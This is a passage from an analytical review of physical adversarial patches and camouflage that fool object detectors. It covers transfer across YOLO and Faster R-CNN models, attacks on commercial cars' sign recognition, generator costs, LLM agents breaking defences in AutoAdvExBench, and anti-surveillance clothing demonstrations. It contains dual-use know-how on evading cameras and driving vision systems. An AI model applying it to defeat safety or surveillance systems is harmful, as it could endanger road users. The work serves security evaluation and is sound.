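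Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between their rendered scenes and the photographs. That figure compares only the two overall averages, 45.96% and 45.26%, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond three metres, their method overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points.

Further tests used 59 rendered scenes centred on a single object and 28 rendered driving scenes with traffic signs. Patches generally worked best near the view used to make them. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way often weakened the attack much more than moving it the other way, because a car sees a roadside sign from only one side. Two detectors also responded differently to the same changes in view.

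Expectation over transformation, the practice of optimising a pattern over many simulated distortions, was the only technique that greatly widened the range of conditions in which a patch worked. Patches made without it hardly worked away from the original view. Most of the benefit came from simulating rotation, perspective and scale, while simulating blur alone achieved almost nothing. GAN patches may work in only a narrow range of conditions, because Hu's team gained little from training theirs with simulated distortions. Yuan and Zhang did not test GAN patches, so their results don't show how narrow that range is.

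### Detectors the patch was not made for

An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use has to rely on transfer, which means a patch made for one detector also fooling another. Hu and colleagues made a GAN patch for each of six detectors and tested every patch on all six. The averages in the last column of this table are calculated from their individual results.

| Patch made for | mAP on that detector | Average mAP on the other five |
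|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 40.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 50.7% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 39.8% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 53.4% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 37.0% |

With a GAN patch, mAP averaged 21.8% on the detector the patch was made for and 43.6% on the others. With a plain grey patch, it was 67.9%. So the GAN patches kept about half of their advantage over the grey patch when the detector changed.

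The averages don't show that some patches failed completely. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 61.54% with a plain grey patch and between 52.54% and 61.78% with the five patches made for versions of YOLO, so at least one of those five was no better than grey. The patch made for Faster R-CNN did more damage to most of the YOLO detectors than to Faster R-CNN, which suggests that Faster R-CNN is simply harder to fool.

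Making a patch look natural seems to weaken it more on detectors it wasn't made for. The pixel-optimised patch by Thys and colleagues, made for YOLOv2, lowered the average mAP of the other five detectors to 17.4%, while the natural-looking GAN patch for YOLOv2 lowered it to 40.7%. On YOLOv2 itself, the two patches differed by only about ten points.

Training one patch against several detectors at once did not make it work better on unfamiliar ones in this case. Hu's team trained a GAN patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together. On the three detectors left out of this training, it did slightly worse than the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny alone.

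### Physical attacks made without a GAN

The choice of detectors may be part of the problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a pattern made for one model comes to depend on that model's own decision boundaries, and that adding similar models does little to prevent this. They measure how alike two models $D_a$ and $D_b$ are by comparing their gradients, $g_a$ and $g_b$, for the same image:

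$$S(D_a, D_b) = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b \rangle}{\lVert g_a \rVert_2 \, \lVert g_b \rVert_2}$$

The similarity is close to 1 if the pattern should change in the same direction to fool both models, and negative if a change that helps against one tends to hurt against the other. The team chose four detectors with low similarity and optimised a camouflage texture for a whole car against all of them. In simulation, optimising against two closely related detectors produced much weaker camouflage than using two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector helped little.

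For the physical test, the researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car in printed film and photographed it from various distances and angles. They counted the camouflage as successful when the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. It succeeded 65.71% of the time against the detectors used to make it, 72.76% against a group of convolutional networks, and 70.63% against a group of transformers, a newer type of architecture. These rates are about ten percentage points lower than in simulation.

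Hu's shirt hid its wearer at a broadly similar rate, 56% to 76% of the time, but only from the detector it was made for. The car's camouflage also worked on unfamiliar detectors. It had the further advantages of covering the whole car and not having to look like an ordinary picture.

Two other attacks from 2026 optimise patches directly, and their digital results can be compared with those of natural-looking patches. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to disrupt the detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes, all at the same time. On the five detectors that also appear in Hu's tests, their patches left an average mAP of 12.5% on the detector each was made for and 17.3% on the others, compared with 24.4% and 47.4% for the GAN patches. The paper's table and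 text are inconsistent about which axis lists the detectors under attack, but these averages are the same either way. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different image sizes and may have used different patch sizes.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran the rival attacks themselves. They made their patch with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, so only the results on the third detector, SSD, show whether it transfers to an unfamiliar model. On photographs from the COCO collection, their patch reduced SSD's mAP to 32.08%. With a natural-looking patch made for another detector, it was 45.71%, only about six points lower than with a plain white square (52.07%).

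The evidence from printed versions of these two attacks is more limited. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of successful attacks and describe high success rates without giving figures. Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a patch 24 centimetres square at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, either facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to one side. They tried each combination of distance and angle 20 times and report the most consistent success when the wearer faced the camera. They call 1.5 metres far range, although the wearer in Hu's videos stood further away.

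### Cars on the market

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) made an early claim of success against a commercial product in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They report that their printed signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving, although they had no access to its model. This result covers only one car, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

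Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four unnamed car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their results could apply to at least a third of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They tried three published attacks meant to stop a system from recognising a sign, using stop signs and 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs. They made each pattern with a publicly available model and relied on it transferring to the cars' systems.

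In 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the original tests on research models, their versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published rates. An attack could still be completely reliable against a particular function of a particular car. The original paper for one such attack had reported a transfer rate below 20%, so both high and low success rates on research models were a poor guide to results on cars.

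The researchers found that many of the failures probably happened because the cars kept a recognised sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a system therefore has to work at every moment when the system might recognise the sign, whereas a pattern meant to make the system report a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the system has $n$ separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

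$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and $n$ = 20, the attack hides a real sign only about 12% of the time but creates a false one almost every time. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so the results from frame to frame are not independent and the true gap may be smaller. Wang and colleagues use a more detailed model and find that some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fall to 6.6% or less once they account for this memory, even when the attacker has full access to the recognition model.

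None of the three attacks searches a GAN for natural-looking images, so the car tests are only indirect evidence about GAN patterns. A GAN patch meant to hide a sign would have to overcome the same memory, and the digital results give little reason to expect it to transfer better. However, this memory would preserve false detections like those caused by the GAN-generated logos of Kotuliak and colleagues, which made detectors report traffic signs that were not there. Kotuliak's team tested the logos on standard detectors, and Wang's team tried only hiding attacks on the cars.

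## What generators change about the scale and automation of attacks

The failed attacks on commercial cars each needed a printed sign and a car to drive past it. A generator could produce thousands of designs during one such drive, but more designs do not always mean more successful attacks. "Scale" can refer to four separate quantities:

- **Patterns per unit of computation:** how many different designs an attacker can make in a given time.
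- **People or scenes per pattern:** how many wearers or places one design works for.
- **Models per pattern:** how many vision systems one design misleads.
- **Physical copies:** how many printed objects someone puts in front of cameras.

A generator clearly increases the first. It can help with the second by supplying varied designs, but it does little for the other two.

### The cost of another design

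A trained generator makes each new pattern in one pass, whereas a latent search, like the one used to make the dog patches, repeats the whole optimisation for every patch.

| Method | Output | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel optimisation (Sharif and colleagues, 2016) | One spectacle design | Up to about 4.5 hours on a laptop |
| Optimisation-based attack timed by Xiao and colleagues | 1,000 altered images | More than 3 hours |
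| Trained AdvGAN generator (Xiao and colleagues) | 1,000 altered images | Less than 0.01 seconds, after training |
| Latent search without gradients (Lapid and colleagues) | One patch | Up to 110,000 trial patches |

Only the two middle rows compare methods on the same task. To count the generator's training as well, suppose it takes time $T$, while each generated image takes $g$ and each optimised image takes $s$. Making $N$ images then takes $T + Ng$ with the generator and $Ns$ without it, so the generator is faster overall when

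$$N > \frac{T}{s - g}$$

In Xiao's comparison, the optimization attack took at least 10.8 seconds per image, while a trained generator took close to zero. If training took six hours, a figure chosen for illustration, the generator would take less total time than optimization after about 2,000 images.

Training a generator would soon be worth the effort for someone altering a large collection of digital photographs, but not for someone who wants one pair of adversarial spectacles. In their tests with printed spectacles, Sharif and colleagues trained each generator for a particular wearer, network and goal, so changing any of these meant training again.

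A generator also has fewer useful designs than latent vectors. Sharif and colleagues drew 48 designs from each spectacle generator because they judged that 48 captured most of the patterns it could make. They also trained generators for six other frame shapes, and three of these shapes worked about as well as the original. An attacker can therefore vary the shape as well as the colouring, though this takes more training.

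### Ten pairs of spectacles for about 40 people

A pattern that works for many people can be made without a GAN. Thys and colleagues used pixel optimisation to make a patch meant to hide anyone who carried it. Spectacles for evading face recognition are harder to share, because the recogniser has learned each person's face separately.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a few spectacle frame designs could work for a large group of people. They used two networks that recognise 143 people, with one photograph of each person for training and another for testing. They trained their generators on the faces of up to 100 people, then tried the frames on people they had left out. Training on many different faces produced frames that looked less like real spectacles, so for groups of 50 or more they sorted the faces into clusters of ten similar people and trained a separate generator for each cluster.

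They then produced 100 designs and looked for the small set that worked for the most people. If $A_g$ is the group of people who can dodge with design $g$, the coverage of a set of designs $S$ among $n$ people is

$$\mathrm{coverage}(S) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{g \in S} A_g\right|}{n}$$

A set of designs scores higher on this measure when the designs work for different people. Suppose two designs each work for four people out of ten, with three people in common. Together they cover only five people. Replacing the second with a design that works for three people the first doesn't cover raises the total to seven.

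There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten designs from 100, so the researchers used an approximate method that guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. With generators trained on 100 people, ten designs let 92% of the remaining people dodge one network and 94% dodge the other. That is about 40 of the 43 people left, or four people per design. Five designs from a generator trained on only five people let more than half of the others dodge recognition.

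These results are digital. The researchers used the test photographs to choose the best ten designs, so an attacker who had to choose beforehand would probably cover fewer people. Each wearer would also need to know which pair worked for them. However, the researchers deliberately picked photographs that the networks recognised with high confidence, which made dodging harder.

Of the universal-frame attacks made for the larger architecture, 82% also worked on the compact one, but only 26% of those made for the compact architecture worked on the larger one. GAN patches for person detectors transferred less well than a pixel-optimised patch, so generators offer no general advantage in the number of models misled.

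### The work outside the computer

An attacker still has to choose a target, obtain a model to test against, print the pattern, put it in place and check that it works. Sharif and colleagues give the "significant manual effort" of physical attacks as a reason for limiting their experiments. Testing the universal frames on real wearers would have needed more people than they could manage.

Faster computation shortens only one part of an attack. Suppose a design takes 4.5 hours to compute, and printing, wearing and filming it take another 16. Eliminating the computation would shorten the job from 20.5 hours to 16, or by about 22%. It would save even less of the attacker's own time, because the computation can run overnight.

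Generators can reduce some of this work indirectly. One trained on printable colours should waste fewer prints, and a natural-looking sticker may stay in place longer before somebody removes it. But a generator cannot reveal which software a camera runs.

### What language-model agents can do

Writing the attack code used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work language models can do, using a set of published defences against adversarial examples. An agent (a language model that can write and run programs) is given a defence's code and has to produce images that defeat it.

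One agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled teaching exercises, but only 13% of those taken from researchers' real code. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Evidently, much of the difficulty was in working through untidy research code, as well as in knowing how adversarial examples work.

These rates are out of date. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a collection of the agents' logs, lists GPT-4o, o1, o3, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or 2025. Later models are much better at programming and would probably break more of the defences. The benchmark also uses only digital images and gives the agent each defence's code, which an attacker in the street usually lacks. Better scores would mean that more people could compute a pattern without specialist training, but somebody would still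 have to print and place it.

### A shirt made for YOLO

Simon Weckert's shirt shows how simple the automated part can be. Weckert explains in Koebler (2026), *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, that he installed YOLO, a family of public detectors used in some version by many cameras, and began with a random pattern. After each test he changed the colours, or rotated or flipped parts of the design, and checked the detector's confidence that a person was present. He repeated this until it no longer detected a person.

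Exactly which method Weckert used is unclear. Changing a design and keeping whatever lowers the score is a black-box search, but he also mentions "gradient ascent", which normally needs the model's weights. PetaPixel describes a second AI system in the loop, whereas Koebler's account includes only YOLO. Neither account mentions a GAN, and the method doesn't need one in either version.

Koebler, a journalist, tested the shirt in front of Weckert's camera. The software drew a box around him labelled "person". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away, and he got the same result when he repeated the test. This is independent evidence that the shirt can work, but the artist supplied both the camera and the software. Koebler does not describe trying an ordinary shirt in the same position, so some of the effect may have come from covering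 his body.

Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin station, but he does not claim that it works on them, because the police have not said which software they use. According to enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, he also says that no pattern is guaranteed to defeat every system in all conditions. He plans to release a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, which suggests that he does not expect one pattern to last. Automation makes these updates easier to produce.

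### Thirty-one million tests and a Toyota

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City. The project began with attacks on individual detectors and later used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model draws a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object. Swearingen says the model now produces new patterns every minute, and that he has run about 31 million tests over the past year.

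That is roughly one test per second around the clock, which would be impossible with printed fabric. Fast Company Middle East (2026) confirms that the tests were digital and adds that Swearingen used AI throughout, including to build and train the model. The reports describe a trained system that generates patterns, but mention no discriminator and do not call it a GAN. Reinforcement learning can reward a pattern for fooling a detector even if the pattern resembles no real picture.

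On 7 August 2026, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras record passing vehicles for police and other customers. "We proved it was effective," he told reporters. The camera still recorded the car, but he says the software did not detect it.

Nobody outside the project appears to have verified this. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that the public evidence covers one test on one camera, and that the project had published no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. Donut Media, a motoring channel, planned to release footage, but it had helped to cover the car and was a partner in the demonstration. Without the camera's logs, and repeated passes by the same car with and without the pattern, one missed detection is not enough to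 judge how reliable the pattern is.

Some reports also make the digital results sound stronger than they are. TechSpot reports Swearingen's claim that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tested, but according to Centrum.cz, the project acknowledges that no single pattern reliably fools all 11. The claim therefore applies to the patterns as a group and gives little indication of how many models any one of them misleads. Some of the models may not be open-source either. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), which describes the project's research platform, says they include production models extracted from deployed cameras.

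Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports a best result of 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%, on a detector taken from a real camera. The figure for the public detector YOLOv5 was 90%. The project acknowledges that these scores are digital, with simulated printing and filming, and that it had full access to the models' weights. These white-box results do not show how well a pattern would work on an unknown camera.

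Even in those conditions, the detector from the real camera found its target in 92 of the 240 cases. Choosing the best pattern from such a large search can also exaggerate its success, because some patterns will suit the test images by luck. A fair estimate would require testing the chosen pattern on new images.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the patterns work either. Swearingen has released few technical details, according to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026). In Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries more broadly that most such products are "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has reason to trust these products without serious testing.

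### Whether automation makes attacks more dangerous

Automated search could increase the danger from adversarial patterns by reducing the work and skill needed to produce them. More people can then attempt attacks and try again when one fails. If some attempts succeed, more attempts should cause more harm.

But cheap designs increase harm only if design is what holds attackers back. A rough formula for the number of successful attacks is

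$$E = C \times p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{scene}}$$

The expected number of successful attacks is $C \times p_{\text{model}} \times p_{\text{scene}}$, where $C$ is the number of physical copies in use, $p_{\text{model}}$ is the chance that a copy is seen by a model it can fool, and $p_{\text{scene}}$ is the chance that it then works at the scene's distance, angle and lighting. With 100 copies and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, about 20 attacks succeed. Generating another million designs doesn't change these numbers unless the attacker can identify better designs among them and print those.

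Attackers may also have easier options. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask what an attacker would realistically do in the scenarios researchers use to justify their work. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticize research on imperceptible changes, since an attacker often has no reason to keep a change that small. Visible patches avoid that problem, but they still have to be more useful to an attacker than covering the sign.

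In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. Among phishing pages that had caused trouble for a working detector, they found tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which anyone can do in an image editor without access to the detector's weights.

These objections are strong when a crude method achieves the same result, but it doesn't always. A covered stop sign is obvious to drivers and to whoever maintains the road, while a sticker that resembles ordinary graffiti might stay up for weeks. The phishing evidence also comes from websites, where an attacker can try many variations with little effort and see which work. It does not show what people would do against cameras, especially once they can buy a shirt printed with a pattern that someone else has computed.

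Hiding a car's number plate offers limited protection from vehicle surveillance. Centrum.cz reports that Flock's software also records the make, model, colour and distinctive marks, so the car can still be searched for without its plate. Covering the plate is also illegal under Czech law. No Czech rule directly bans an adversarial pattern on the bodywork, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days. If the pattern prevents the software from detecting the car at all, the software creates no searchable record of it, but if the pattern fails, it makes the car unusually easy to describe.

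Another reply is that attacks unlike earlier ones are more likely to succeed, as Sharif and colleagues argue, because defenders have not prepared for them. If 100 people wear the same pattern and a camera operator trains the software to resist it, all 100 lose their protection. If each person wore a different pattern, and the training worked only against the one the operator had seen, the other 99 would still be protected.

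Sellers already limit the release of their patterns. According to Centrum.cz, noRecognition offers clothing in runs of 50 and sells some designs only once, and Swearingen withholds his strongest patterns so that camera operators cannot use them to retrain their models. These limits are the best argument that a fast generator increases the danger, because a generator makes it affordable to give each customer a unique design.

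Generating many patterns helps an attacker only if they differ in ways that affect the defence. A hundred patterns from one generator may look distinct to people but still share features that a patch detector can learn. NAPGuard's high scores on published natural patches suggest this. The attacker may then need a new kind of generator, which takes more work than sampling another latent vector.

Both cases from August 2026 are demonstrations by people who want publicity, and neither involved a reported crime, so they do not settle the argument. They do show that there are buyers. Centrum.cz reports that noRecognition's crowdfunding campaign raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000, and enikos.gr reports that Weckert's shirt costs $75.60. Ordinary clothing sales can put many physical copies into use without wearers needing to understand the attack.

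### Privacy and testing

Neither Swearingen nor Weckert presents his project as a tool for crime. Swearingen says he wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and that he felt uneasy about attending a protest where cameras might follow the participants. Weckert told Koebler that software able to detect someone lying on the ground could bring the police to homeless people. He also treats the shirt as a public statement, which it can be even when it fails to hide its wearer. Someone relying on it to avoid identification needs much better evidence that it works, especially since the footage is stored and a person can still watch it.

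The same automation helps organisations test their own cameras. They have the model's weights, know where each camera points and can read its logs, so they avoid several obstacles that an outside attacker faces. They can generate many patterns, print the best few and compare them with plain patches at the distances that matter. Sharif and colleagues recommend varied adversarial examples for this kind of evaluation.

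Privacy campaigners and camera operators have opposite interests in publishing the results. Operators need to see the strongest patterns to fix the weakness, so Swearingen keeps his private. That secrecy may help his customers for longer, but it also prevents them from independently checking how well their clothing works.
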